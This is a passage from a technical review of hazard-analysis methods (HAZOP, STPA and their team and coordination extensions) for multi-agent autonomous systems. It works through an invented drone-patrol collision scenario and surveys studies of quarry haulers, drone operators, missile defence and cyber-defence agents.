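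Whether they collide depends on where each drone is during those ten seconds. If the radio failed by itself, A might be anywhere in its sector, and the drones would usually miss each other. But X can choose when to interrupt the link, and can wait until A is at the far edge, where its route home crosses B's route in. X could also draw A there whenever it wanted by placing a heated dummy at that edge.

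*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes HAZOP as assuming that a problem can arise only from a deviation. The patrol example barely satisfies that assumption. Its only deviation is the lost link. After that, every part of the team does exactly what its designers intended, so there is no second fault to explain the collision.

The lost link also weakens the swarm's protection against collisions. Giacomossi and colleagues drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together to cause an accident, for a collision inside their swarm. Two drones must be on a collision course, the planning software that keeps the swarm apart must fail, and the drones' own obstacle sensors must fail too. Requiring all three events makes a collision less likely if they have separate causes. In the yard, a single interruption puts the drones on a collision course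 and removes the shared position reports. Only obstacle sensors could then prevent a collision, and the patrol drones have none. Giacomossi and colleagues include these sensors in their design but leave it to later flight tests to show that they react fast enough. Their design also includes encryption to keep outsiders from taking control of the swarm, but encryption does not prevent jamming.

### When the link comes back

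X can achieve its goal by leaving a sector empty, without causing a collision. Suppose X interrupts A's link for 11 seconds, by which time A has started home. If A runs ArduPilot's software, it will keep flying home after the link recovers, because ArduPilot leaves a drone in return mode until a pilot selects another mode. B is on its way to A's sector when A's heartbeat resumes. If the designers programmed B to stop covering for any neighbour that is back in contact, B turns round, leaving A's sector unguarded until the operator notices.

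Such a rule for B would be natural. *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026) describes a simulated patrol in which about ten robots shifted their areas to make up for failed ones and shifted again when those robots rejoined. But in the yard, A's heartbeat shows only that A is working, not that it is patrolling. Adding A's current task to the heartbeat would solve this with almost no overhead.

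Both of these dangers come from an assumption about what a heartbeat means. In one case B assumes that a silent drone has left its sector, and in the other that a drone sending a signal has returned to duty. Along with hazards and recommendations, HAZOP–UML lists the assumptions the analyst made, which experts on the system then have to confirm. Any expert asked to confirm the first assumption would doubt it.

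### Why one drone's software cannot settle the conflict

Software engineers call this kind of problem a feature interaction, in which two functions developed separately by different people work well alone but badly together. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone that carries a donor organ between hospitals. One function flies the drone to its destination as quickly as possible. Another lands it at the nearest safe place when the battery falls below 10%. In strong turbulence the battery drains early, and the two functions issue conflicting commands.

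The usual solution is to give one function priority, so the drone lands safely but the organ may spoil. Chu and colleagues instead relax the requirements only as much as needed to remove the conflict. For instance, the drone might fly more slowly and delay landing until the battery reaches 8%. They tested this in simulation with four functions on one drone.

This works because both commands pass through the same computer, which can compare them. The return rule and the cover rule run on two aircraft that can't communicate with each other, so no computer receives both commands. The same limit applies to the simpler rule in PX4, another open-source autopilot. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, when several emergency rules trigger at once, the drone takes the most severe of the actions they call for. That resolves conflicts within A and within B but not between them, so the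 designers have to find the conflict beforehand.

### Looking for pairs

We could look for it by examining every pair of deviations, but there are too many to check by hand. With 420 deviations there are 420 × 419 ÷ 2 = 87,990 pairs. At the pace of the HAZOP–UML study of the factory robot PHRIENDS, roughly three minutes a deviation, the 420 single deviations would take about 21 hours and the pairs about 4,400 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Doubling the team to ten nodes gives 1,785,105 pairs, about 20 times as many.

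Checking every pair of deviations might not reveal the collision, since the collision involves only one deviation and the conflict is between two entries in the safeguard column. It therefore makes more sense to list the team's automatic rules and compare them with each other.

Suppose each of three drones has four rules: return home when the link fails, cover for a silent neighbour, go to check a sighting, and return home when the battery is low. That gives 12 rules and 66 pairs, 48 of which involve two different drones. For every pair, the analyst asks whether one event could start both rules, and whether they could then bring two drones to the same place at the same height. At three minutes a pair, this takes less than half a day. The link-failure and cover rules fail the test because a lost link starts both.

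This shorter search finds conflicts between written rules, but it will miss a combination of two ordinary deviations, such as an incomplete order to B just as C's position goes out of date. A group with more time can add the pairs of deviations that involve the worst consequences, or those that X could cause with one action.

### Repairing the design

The two drones can collide only if they are in the same sector at the same height at the same time. The designers can try to change the timing or the height.

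One repair is to change the timing so that B waits 15 seconds before leaving instead of five. B then enters A's sector at second 30, just as A leaves. This leaves no margin and gives X ten more seconds in an unguarded sector. A setting that makes one drone safer by itself could also undo the repair. By default, PX4 makes a drone hover for a while before it acts on most emergencies, so that the operator has time to step in. If the patrol drones did this for five seconds, A would stay in its sector until second 35, and the two drones could meet again.

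B could instead enter at 40 metres, the height A should have just left. But if A's return rule fails and A keeps patrolling, both will be at the same height.

The remaining option is to raise the return height from 50 to 70 metres, above all three patrol heights. A starts climbing at second 10, passes 50 metres at second 15 and is at 60 metres when B comes in below it. By second 25, A has reached 70 metres, 20 metres above B. The longer climb delays A's exit from the sector from second 30 to second 40, but the two drones are no longer at the same height. This is a good repair for the original scenario, and it changes only one number.

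### Analysing the repair

The new return height is part of the design, so the group has to analyse it like any other part. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, asks operators in its guidance *Hazard identification* (2022) to repeat the search for hazards when they modify a facility or find a weakness in one of its safeguards. It also tells them to allow for combinations of failures, even those that appear highly unlikely.

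The group first writes down the design intent of the repair, which is that a drone without a link flies home at 70 metres, above the rest of the team. Then it applies the guideword More and asks what happens if more than one drone does this. If X interrupts the links of A and C at the same time, both climb to 70 metres and converge above the landing pad, and neither can hear the other.

The old rule would have kept those two apart.

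| Drones that lose their links | Heights on the way home, old rule | Heights on the way home, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 and 50 metres | 70 and 70 metres |
| A and C | 50 and 60 metres | 70 and 70 metres |
| B and C | 50 and 60 metres | 70 and 70 metres |

The repair has removed one collision but increased the number of pairs that can meet on the way home from one to three, because the return height is a minimum. Lower drones climb to it and higher ones stay where they are, so any minimum above the patrol heights sends the whole team home at the same height. PX4's *Return Mode (Multicopter)* works the same way, with a default of 60 metres. The 15-metre default in ArduPilot's *RTL Mode* would leave the patrol drones well separated at 40, 50 and 60 metres, but A would fly home below the top of the mast. No single minimum both clears the mast and keeps all three drones ten metres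 apart.

The need for two lost links is a weak reason to dismiss this case, especially in the yard, where X may need only one jammer to interrupt both. Some teams in the process industries have a policy of dismissing cases that require two failures, which they call "double jeopardy". A case study published by H2Tools describes a coordinator who objected to this practice at a new workplace. The team leader considered the disagreement a minor technical detail, and none of the auditors and government inspectors who had visited over the years had challenged the practice. The case study supports the coordinator's objection.

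Many links can also fail at once at an ordinary event. In July 2023 an operator in Melbourne launched 500 drones for a light display over the harbour. Flight Safety Foundation's *Drone Swarm Goes Awry* reports that the ground control computer lost contact with about 400 of them, which fell into the water. ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) summarises the official investigation's lessons about checklists and knowing the equipment, and does not mention an attacker.

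### The next repair

Giacomossi and colleagues planned for the whole swarm returning at once by assigning each drone a return height in advance, based on its identity. For the patrol team, the designers might choose 70 metres for A, 80 for B and 90 for C. This resolves the convergence at 70 metres, so the group goes through the guidewords again.

- More: the yard buys extra drones. With ten metres between layers and a ceiling of 120 metres, there is room for six.
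- Less: a drone returns lower than planned. ArduPilot keeps the return height below any altitude limit that the operator has set. If that limit is 75 metres, B and C will both fly home just under it.
- Part of: the operator gives A and B their new heights but forgets C, which still has 70 metres from the previous repair. C and A then share a layer.
- Other than: a drone flies at the wrong height because its own measurement is wrong.

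The last of these has happened. In March 2025, one of a swarm of 540 drones in Durham, England, climbed to 196 metres and left its permitted area. Its motors then cut out and it fell into a hedge. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) attributes this to vibration, possibly from a worn motor, that corrupted the drone's satellite position and height estimate. A ten-metre gap between layers would not protect against an error that large.

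The layers separate the drones on the way home but not during landing, because they all come down on the same pad. C has to descend from 90 metres through the layers at 80 and 70, where B and A may be arriving. By default, PX4 lands each drone on arrival without waiting, so the landing order depends on which drone arrives first.

In May 2023, drones from a light display near Bath collided while returning home. AAIB's *Uvify Ifo* records that 638 drones completed their programmed flight without incident and that problems began when they switched to return-to-home mode. *Collision during swarming*, a summary of the same accident by the British aviation safety charity CHIRP, says that several drones flew out of formation and the pilot stopped the whole fleet. When the drones started down, the same ones strayed again, and the pilot landed the swarm in order of altitude because the batteries were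 running low. Three drones had broken arms. That pilot could still send commands to the fleet, but drones that return because their links have failed cannot receive an order to stop or wait their turn, so the patrol designers would do better to give each drone its own landing pad.

Each round is fairly quick if the group considers only single deviations. Three attributes of the new rule (the height, the timing and which drones it applies to) and seven guidewords make 21 prompts, or about an hour's work. Pairing those 21 with the original 420 would add 8,820 combinations, so the group should instead compare the new rule with the other automatic rules, as before.

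The rounds end when the group is willing to accept the remaining risks, which for the patrol team include a drone with a false height reading. The group might accept that risk because nobody works in the yard at night. It should record that reason in the worksheet, because the reason will no longer be true if the company starts a night shift.

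## Where have these methods been used, and what did they find?

The patrol team is an invented example of how a hazard can arise, so it can't show whether analysts find such hazards in real machines. Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden have tried guidewords on a real team of machines that dig, crush and carry rock at a quarry.

### Guidewords at a quarry

The quarry is a system of systems, meaning a group of systems that can each work alone but are combined for a common purpose. An excavator feeds rock to a mobile crusher. Driverless, battery-powered haulers carry the crushed rock to a second, fixed crusher. Some haulers fill up from the mobile crusher's conveyor belt and others from a human-driven wheel loader. A fleet control system gives each hauler its missions and manages traffic, while a site operator watches from a control room.

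In *Controlling interactions with other systems*, Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat explain how they interpreted four of the guidewords at this site. The examples in the last column come from *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, a fuller study of the quarry by Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat.

| Guideword | Reading at the quarry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | An expected message or human action does not happen | A hauler never receives the wheel loader's position |
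| More | Something happens in excess or without being needed | A hauler sends the same message to the site management system twice |
| Late | The right thing happens too late | The wheel loader's position arrives late |
| Incorrect | The content of a message is wrong | A hauler receives the wrong mission or route |

Javed and colleagues also use the guideword "more" for a machine that goes too fast and for changes in the surroundings or the number of machines.

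In the fuller study, Ul Muram and colleagues divided eight systems into subsystems and applied the guidewords to speeds, positions, messages and routes. They chose the consequences of each deviation from a list of eleven, ranging from an unfinished mission to loss of life. Under the guideword "Late", for example, the hauler may steer by a position that the wheel loader has already left, even if both machines are working correctly.

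The recommendations are more uneven. The group proposes roadside radio units for late positions, laser sensors as a back-up for failures of satellite positioning, and an efficient networking protocol for an incorrect route. The last remedy does not fit the problem. The worksheet lists the cause as a mistaken command that the site management system failed to catch, and a better network would still deliver that command.

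A worksheet lists the causes of a deviation but doesn't record whether one is enough or several must coincide, so Ul Muram and colleagues used the hazards from the HAZOP to build fault trees. They put an accident at the top, such as a human injury, and worked down to the events that could produce it. An OR gate joins events when any one is enough, and an AND gate joins events that must all occur.

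One branch runs from human injury to a communication failure, then to an incorrect mission. Below that are two events: a person gives a wrong command, and the site management system fails to detect it. A reliable check at the site server blocks this path to an injury if the gate requires both events, but if either is enough, a wrong command can still lead to an injury.

The group judged communication failure to be the most vulnerable event in the trees. This ranking is an expert opinion, since the published trees show no probabilities. To avoid errors, the group also removed events that appeared in more than one place. Those repeated events would be worth marking in an analysis that includes an adversary, because an event that feeds several branches makes a good target. The study does not consider an adversary who chooses targets, although its "Late" row lists a "manipulated" communication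 link as a cause, along with downtime and loss of the satellite signal.

Ul Muram and colleagues publish extracts from their worksheets but do not give the total number of hazards they identified. They criticise an earlier STPA study of the same quarry for leaving out the causes of communication failures and the influence of the surroundings. They do not compare the two lists of hazards, although doing so would have been a good test of both methods on one team.

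### Handing a hauler to a person

The haulers normally run automatically, but a person with a handheld remote control takes over a single hauler to start it in the morning, remove it for repair or add it to the working fleet. In *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat compared two possible designs for this handover. Baumgart works for Volvo Construction Equipment, whose research project provided the case.

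| Stage | Design 1: through fleet control | Design 2: through the hauler |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The remote control asks fleet control for the hauler | The remote control asks the hauler directly |
| Release | Fleet control removes the hauler from the fleet and informs it | The hauler asks fleet control to release it, and fleet control does so |
| Confirmation | Fleet control tells the remote control that the hauler is free | Fleet control tells the hauler that it is free |
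| Connection | The remote control connects to the hauler, which approves | The hauler changes to manual mode and informs the remote control |

The analysts drew each design as a sequence diagram. A short program then turned the diagram into a worksheet that listed the machines and the messages between them. The analysts could fill in the rest with help from technical experts. They combined HAZOP with failure mode and effects analysis, a method for identifying how each component could fail.

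The weak point was timing. A hauler that leaves fleet control too early has no controller, and one that connects to remote control too early can receive commands from two controllers at once. Both designs allow a gap between leaving the fleet and joining remote control. Only the connected controller's emergency button can stop a hauler, so in the worst case a hauler in this gap has no working emergency stop. One lost message at the wrong moment is enough to cause this, even if no machine has a fault.

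The worksheet also has a column for location, because the same failure can have different effects in different parts of the quarry. If the wrong hauler responds to the remote control in the area where people repair machines, it may hit someone, and the analysts gave risks to people a severity of 9 out of 10. At the charging station, it would damage the charger and halt production, which they rated 6.

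Baumgart and colleagues left the site operator, who can also change a hauler's status, out of the published diagrams to keep them small. The diagrams therefore show only two of the three possible sources of commands.

### People who supervise drones

Several groups that study drone teams have used STPA instead of guidewords. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applied it to an abstract model in which software proposes plans for a fleet and one operator approves or rejects them. Earlier studies had suggested that one person could directly control only four or five vehicles but supervise about 12.

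The analysts examined the operator's "approve" command under STPA's four categories. The operator can fail to approve a good plan, approve a bad one, or approve a plan so late that it no longer suits the mission. The category for actions that stop too soon or last too long doesn't apply, because approval is a single command with no duration.

They then looked for causes. Besides the planner that revises its plans too often for the operator to keep up, they describe a plan that becomes urgent after it reaches the operator, without an alert. A good plan can also go out of date between approval and execution because the operator approved it far in advance, interference delayed the command, or the software cannot detect that the plan no longer applies.

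The full analysis produced 130 such scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions. One recommendation is to alert the operator when a task becomes urgent, which raises the question of how the alert should differ from routine messages. Many such questions remain open because the model is abstract and doesn't specify a particular screen, radio or aircraft. This abstraction also makes the results applicable to many different fleets. The analysis covers operators, software and the environment, but not an opponent who tries to exploit the delays.

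In *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues (2021) studied small drones that act on their own while a person watches and can step in. They built trees of hazards around the points where people and drones interact, and checked the trees against recent incidents reported by the media and regulators. They concluded that the trees effectively covered a wide variety of uses. Six experts also used the trees to find hazards in example missions, which helped them think about safety.

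Comparing a hazard list with real incidents is a better test of its completeness than asking the people who compiled it. But the comparison only covers hazards that have already caused trouble and been reported. A conflict between two drones' automatic rules, like the one in the storage yard, might not have happened yet, so the comparison could miss it.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) uses STPA to identify safety constraints for a team consisting of a ground station, a human flight lead and an unmanned wingman whose neural network keeps it in formation. A separate safety system prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside a permitted area. Analysts therefore don't have to predict everything the network might do, but someone still has to think of each constraint.

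There is some evidence that extending STPA to teams reveals more. Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied STPA-Teaming to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier analysis of the same team had missed. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Kopeikin developed the method and a second analysis of any system may find more regardless of the method used.

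### STPA-Coordination, step by step

Another extension, which Kip Johnson named STPA-Coordination in the 2017 doctoral thesis *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, deals with decision-makers who depend on one another. It adds four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination to ordinary STPA, to give the analyst specific things to check.

*Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides on the method, distinguishes coordination from communication. Two operators may hear each other perfectly and still disagree about who decides.

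Stensrud and colleagues used STPA-Coordination at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, on a course that certifies drone operators. The trainees took turns in two roles while managing up to three drones. A mission operator assigns tasks and studies the pictures, and a vehicle operator looks after launches, landings and batteries. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the coordination hazards that could lead to them. A loss might be a crashed drone, and a hazard might be two operators who each think the other is watching its battery.
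2. Draw the control structure. The Norwegian version includes both operators, the drones, the instructor and the drones' own decision software.
3. Look for unsafe control actions under each of the nine elements, which include authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding.
4. Work out how those actions could lead to a loss, and write design constraints to prevent it.

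The third step differs most from ordinary STPA. Suppose the mission operator says "bring drone 2 back" and nothing happens. Under communication, the analyst asks whether the vehicle operator heard the words, since a louder radio would help only if they didn't. Under authority, the analyst asks whether the vehicle operator took the words as an order or as a colleague's suggestion. Under predictability, the analyst asks whether both operators know what drone 2 will do with its unfinished task.

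In the second step, Stensrud and colleagues also drew the work as a network. Its nodes are functions, such as tracking a vehicle or managing a battery, and its links show commands, information or a need to coordinate. The network makes it easier to spot a function that many others depend on, even when two people share that function.

The five-day course had a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Observers collected voice recordings, system messages, notes and debriefings. The analysis covers two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the operators completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud.

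The main findings concern people and software that were working but did not fit together:

- Operators sometimes mistook an order for a message between equals, or the reverse, especially when they changed roles. Tasks then started late.
- Alerts such as "new detection" were useful one at a time but sometimes overwhelmed operators who were managing several drones, so they missed cues.
- The drones' emergency procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low. Operators were nevertheless unsure which sensor the drones would favour and whether they would continue a task.

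The group proposes an interface that shows the status of each task and who has authority to give which commands. It also proposes better filtering of alerts, stronger fail-safe software, and training operators in scenarios with "dynamic adversaries". The analysis does not include an adversary.

Stensrud and colleagues are more confident about the benefits than their evidence allows. They write that the constraints and training directly made authority clearer and helped operators predict events, but they report no measurements from before and after a change. They also say the method achieves a completeness that ad hoc analysis cannot match, but they did not run an ad hoc analysis of the same sessions. Their observations of confused roles and missed alerts are more persuasive because they come from people flying real drones.

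The method can generate a lot of material. In the master's thesis *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy*, Pennington (2024) applied it to a "loyal wingman", an autonomous aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter, and identified 290 loss scenarios and causal factors and 83 points for designers to consider. Pennington and colleagues report in their slides that the modelling took 54 hours. If those hours cover all 290 items, each took about 11 minutes. They also note that the later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system, so software can speed up record-keeping more easily than these steps.

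The wingman's mission of winning control of contested airspace involves an opponent, but the thesis concentrates on coordination between the human and autonomous wingmen. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025) described the method in a *Safety Science* article, *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, and the Norwegian study builds on that article. In *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination*, Matarazzo (2025) applied the method to an autonomous satellite system and derived 139 design constraints from a single relationship between a higher and a lower level of control.

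These totals can't be compared, because an analyst can write one broad constraint or five narrow ones about the same hazard, and because some totals count scenarios while others count considerations or constraints. Johnson provides a better measure by comparing the method with official work. He applied STPA-Coordination to plans to fly unmanned aircraft alongside other military and civil traffic, which produced hazardous scenarios and recommendations beyond those in the official analysis. He also applied a version for investigating accidents to a 2003 case in Iraq, in which a Patriot air defence missile hit friendly forces, and found influences on the accident beyond those in the government reports. Both comparisons favour the method, but Johnson, who made them, also invented it.

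### An opponent in air and missile defence

The Patriot case shows that a team facing an enemy can also endanger its own side. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) examined AI systems that would advise crews on battle decisions or make some of them. The five analysts were master's students at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Two worked for the Missile Defense Agency and one was a Marine Corps officer, and they drew on this experience to write the scenarios.

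They divided an engagement into four stages: sensing a threat, communicating about it, engaging it, and assessing whether it was destroyed. They then drew trees connecting accidents to hazards and to the failures behind them, rated the risks as low, moderate or high, and proposed remedies for each phase of development.

| Attack | Problem with the AI | Main hazards | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
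| A ballistic missile approaches | The crew distrusts the AI's advice and follows its own plan | A slow response, the wrong target, or an interception at the wrong place or time | Time limits for the AI's decisions; regular updates to the crew's operating plans |
| A swarm of drones attacks a ship | The AI has learned from poor data | Mistaken identity; an ineffective response | Monthly updates to the training data; back-up data |
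| An enemy attacks a forward base | Two AI systems, one strategic and one regional, give contradictory advice | Nobody engages the threat, or the attempt fails | Programming before deployment with advice from all the armed services |

The attack on the base comes closest to an emergent hazard. A strategic system might recommend saving interceptors for a larger attack while the regional system recommends firing them at once. Each recommendation could be reasonable given the goal that system's designers set, and the base could still go undefended while people try to resolve the disagreement.

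In all three scenarios the opponent launches the attack, but the main hazards come from weaknesses on the defending side. An opponent who knew about those weaknesses could make them worse. For example, monthly updates help the AI recognise new drones, but an enemy could change the shape of its drones the day after an update. The missile scenario treats the crew's distrust of the AI as the problem, which makes sense if the AI is right. But if the enemy has fooled the AI with decoys, that distrust may be the last safeguard. A worksheet therefore needs two rows for the same human behaviour, one for when the AI is right and one for when the enemy has misled it.

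The analysts identified these failures by reasoning about scenarios they had written themselves. They recommend that the US Department of Defense study the reliability of such AI systems and decide how to verify them.

### Testing against simulated attackers

The UK's public material on autonomous cyber defence focuses more on testing. In April 2025, QinetiQ, a British defence company, described its part in a four-year programme called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence. The company developed a six-phase process for Dstl to evaluate AI agents that protect military networks. Other companies trained the agents, and QinetiQ tested them independently.

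The agents defended a simulated military communication network against two types of attacking agent. The best one then moved to a more realistic simulation. The evaluators measured how well the network's users could still carry out four missions, and they compared several conditions:

- The network runs with no attack and no defence.
- Attackers disrupt the network.
- The defending agent tries to restore the network after an attack.
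- The defending agent runs although nobody is attacking.

Testing without an attack helps find hazards, because a defender that blocks every suspicious message may look excellent during an attack but cut off legitimate users the rest of the time. This hazard corresponds to the guideword "More" or "As well as", applied to the defence itself.

QinetiQ gives no scores, but it mentions differences in how the two simulations were set up and concludes that more varied training could make the agents more robust. The process includes identifying and estimating risks, but the public account doesn't name a method for finding them, such as HAZOP or STPA.

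Like a table-top exercise, such a test covers only the attacks the opponents try, while a worksheet can include an attack nobody has programmed.

A project at the British firm Cambridge Consultants combines some of each approach. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues trained a team of software agents to protect a military convoy in which a driverless vehicle follows one with a driver. They first drew an attack–defence tree, which breaks an attacker's goal into steps and sets possible defences beside them. They then used the tree to define the actions that the agents could learn to use.

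In the main scenario, an insider takes over one of the lead vehicle's electronic modules and sends false positions to take the convoy off course. One agent has to block the false messages, and another then has to reset the navigation system. The reset is needed because the system's filter rejects any position too far from its current estimate, so after the attack it may reject the true position. An analyst could find the same problem by applying the guideword "Part of" to the defence and asking what happens if the team blocks the messages but doesn't reset the system.

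In simulation, the agents stopped the attack and recovered from it. The attacker followed a script, although its location, starting time and the time needed to detect it varied. Cheah and colleagues chose not to train an attacker alongside the defenders, because the two might learn to beat each other but do badly against other opponents. This is sensible for training, but a scripted attacker cannot look for a new route once the defenders close the first. The researchers also warn that a defence can itself be dangerous, for example if it filters out messages that control the engine.

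### Guidewords, teams and adversaries together

The table compares the main studies. An adversary counts fully only if the analysis or test covers its deliberate actions.

| Study | Method | Guidewords | Team | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ul Muram and colleagues, quarry | HAZOP and fault trees | Yes | Yes | No, apart from a "manipulated" link as a cause of delay |
| Baumgart and colleagues, hauler handover | HAZOP with failure mode and effects analysis | Yes | Yes | No |
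| Johnson and colleagues, one operator and a fleet | STPA | No | Yes | No |
| Vierhauser and colleagues, small drones | Hazard trees | No | Yes, people and drones | None described |
| Pennington, loyal wingman | STPA-Coordination | No | Yes | In the setting |
| Stensrud and colleagues, drone operators | STPA-Coordination | No | Yes | Only as a proposal for training |
| Matarazzo, satellites | STPA-Coordination | No | Yes | None described |
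| Cruz and colleagues, air and missile defence | Failure trees and risk ratings | No | Yes, crews and AI systems | Yes, as the source of the attack |
| QinetiQ, network defence | Simulated attacks | No | One defending agent | Yes |
| Cheah and colleagues, convoy | Attack–defence trees and simulation | No | Yes | Yes, following a script |

No study in the table applies guidewords to a team of autonomous agents that faces an adversary, though ten studies are too few to conclude that nobody has done it. The quarry studies apply guidewords to a team without an adversary, and the convoy study examines a team facing an attacker without using guidewords. The security versions of HAZOP for an online shop and a chemical plant use guidewords to analyze attacks, but not on a team of autonomous agents.

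The closest candidate for the full combination is work by Michael and colleagues (2010), cited by Ul Muram and colleagues, on a missile defence made up of several systems. It combines HAZOP with an analysis of the network between the systems to measure whether the software's safety requirements are sufficient. Missile defence always has an opponent, but the work would count as a full combination only if its guidewords also covered what that opponent might do deliberately.

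The quarry worksheet would be a good place to try the combination, because its Late row already allows for a manipulated link. Analysts would need to add who could manipulate the link, what that person would gain, and which deviations in other rows the same person could cause on the same day.

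## How well do these methods find emergent hazards?

The quarry studies list only the hazards that analysts found, so they can't show which ones were missed. Analysts are most likely to miss emergent hazards, because these don't arise from any one machine alone. The term "emergent hazard" covers several problems, and guidewords work better for some of them than for others.

### Kinds of emergent hazard

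According to Adach, Ali and colleagues in *Hazard Analysis on a System of Systems using the Hazard Ontology*, Michael and colleagues' work on missile defence divided emergent hazards into integration, reconfiguration and interoperability hazards. Integration is the broadest category and has three subdivisions. The examples below use the hillside search again.

| Kind | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
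| Integration: interface | A fault passes from one agent to another over a designed link | Drone 2 reports the wrong height, so the coordinator sends drone 3 to the height that drone 2 is really using |
| Integration: proximity | One agent affects another without a designed link | Air from drone 2's rotors pushes drone 3 off course |
| Integration: resource | Agents need more of something than there is, or claim the same part of it | Four drones send video at once and crowd out the helicopter warning |
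| Reconfiguration | The team changes from one arrangement to another | A new coordinator takes over without knowing that a mechanic is working on drone 4, and orders it to take off |
| Interoperability | The receiver interprets a message differently from how the sender meant it | The coordinator measures headings from true north and a borrowed drone measures them from magnetic north |

Connecting systems can add a new cause of an existing kind of accident without creating a new kind. A warship operating alone can fire at the wrong target. If an aircraft starts supplying its targets, a mistake on the aircraft can also cause that accident.

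The categories also overlap. The collision between drones A and B over the storage yard was a resource hazard, because both had claimed the same airspace. It was also a reconfiguration hazard, because they did so while the team was reorganizing to work around a lost link.

### Why one deviation at a time can miss them

A row in a HAZOP worksheet starts with a departure from the design intent, and the compass example has none. The coordinator sends "90 degrees", and the drone receives it and turns to 90 degrees on its own compass. If true and magnetic north differ by ten degrees, after one kilometre the drone will be about 170 metres from where the coordinator expects it. An analyst who applies guidewords to the content of the message will find nothing wrong with it. The guideword "other than" could expose the problem only if the analyst treats the receiver's interpretation as an attribute.

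The analysis can also miss resource hazards because each row considers only one agent's deviation. Suppose a radio channel carries 100 reports a second and each of five drones normally sends 15. Under "More", the analyst imagines one drone sending 25. The total rises from 75 to 85, which is harmless whichever drone it is. But if bad weather makes three drones send 25 at once, the total is 105 and the channel loses messages.

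Reconfiguration hazards may exist only for the few seconds between one arrangement and the next, so drawings of the two arrangements don't show them. Javed and colleagues suggest that the guideword "More" can prompt analysts to think about reconfiguration when the number of machines changes. That helps if someone adds a hauler to the quarry, but it doesn't lead analysts directly to ask what information the other machines have about the new hauler.

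Studying combinations by hand is rarely practical, as the patrol team's 87,990 pairs showed. Some emergent hazards arise without a combination of deviations. In *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, Downes and Chung simulated an unmanned aircraft meeting another aircraft half a nautical mile away. Both followed the British Rules of the Air, which include giving way to an aircraft on the right. From one starting angle, the two turned onto nearly parallel tracks at nearly the same speed and stayed close together, which Downes and Chung call "entrainment". They came within 449 feet (137 metres) of each other. When the starting angle differed by nine degrees, the unmanned aircraft made its emergency manoeuvre and the closest approach was 1,788 feet (545 metres).

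Every turn was legal in both cases. The model is simple and two-dimensional, so the distances are not predictions for real aircraft. But two agents in it followed sound rules into a dangerous position that their designers had not expected.

### Partly failed robots in a swarm

Emergent hazards are especially difficult to find in a robot swarm, where many simple robots produce the group's behaviour without a central controller. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, point out that a swarm's main benefits come from self-organisation, which engineers rarely use. They found that systematic assessment of swarm safety had received little attention, and proposed ten questions for engineers to answer before deploying a swarm.

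Winfield and Nembrini made an early attempt at such an assessment in *Safety in Numbers* (2006), applying failure mode and effects analysis to a swarm that moves towards a beacon while its robots stay within radio range of each other. Robots that failed completely did little harm, because the others lost their signals, steered around them and carried on. A robot with dead motors but a working radio was worse, because its neighbours still treated it as a member and tried to stay in range, which could hold back the swarm.

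This result is evidence that a method based on single failures can find emergent hazards. The analysts started with one broken part in one robot and found an effect on the whole group, because they traced the consequences through the rules that the other robots followed. A guideword study could find the same hazard by applying "Part of" to a robot's failure, as long as the study team doesn't stop at the consequence "robot stops moving". The original analysis dealt with faults, but an adversary might cause the same effect by placing a stationary radio that imitates a robot.

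### What the lane-centring counts measure

A US government study applied both HAZOP and STPA to the same design for automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. According to Hawkins in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance from the University of York, the study found 113 hazardous malfunctions with HAZOP, by applying seven guidewords to 24 functions, and more than 1,000 causal factors with STPA.

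The two totals count different things, so the ninefold difference does not show that STPA found nine times as much. A malfunction is something the system does wrong, such as steering too little. A causal factor is a reason why an unsafe control action might occur, and a single action can have dozens. For example, a failed camera, a loose connector and a software error are three causal factors that may all lead to the same drift out of the lane.

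In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) used both HAZOP and STPA to identify vehicle-level hazards, and had five after merging the results. They used HAZOP only for this step, but also used STPA, with 26 guidewords for causes, to explain how unsafe actions might arise. A longer list of causes is still useful because designers need to know what to prevent, and the study took its 73 safety requirements from STPA and a failure mode analysis, not directly from HAZOP.

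Seven guidewords applied to 24 functions give 168 prompts. Becker and colleagues allowed a prompt to have more than one meaning, so one prompt could yield several malfunctions. Their total of 113 malfunctions therefore doesn't show how many prompts were productive.

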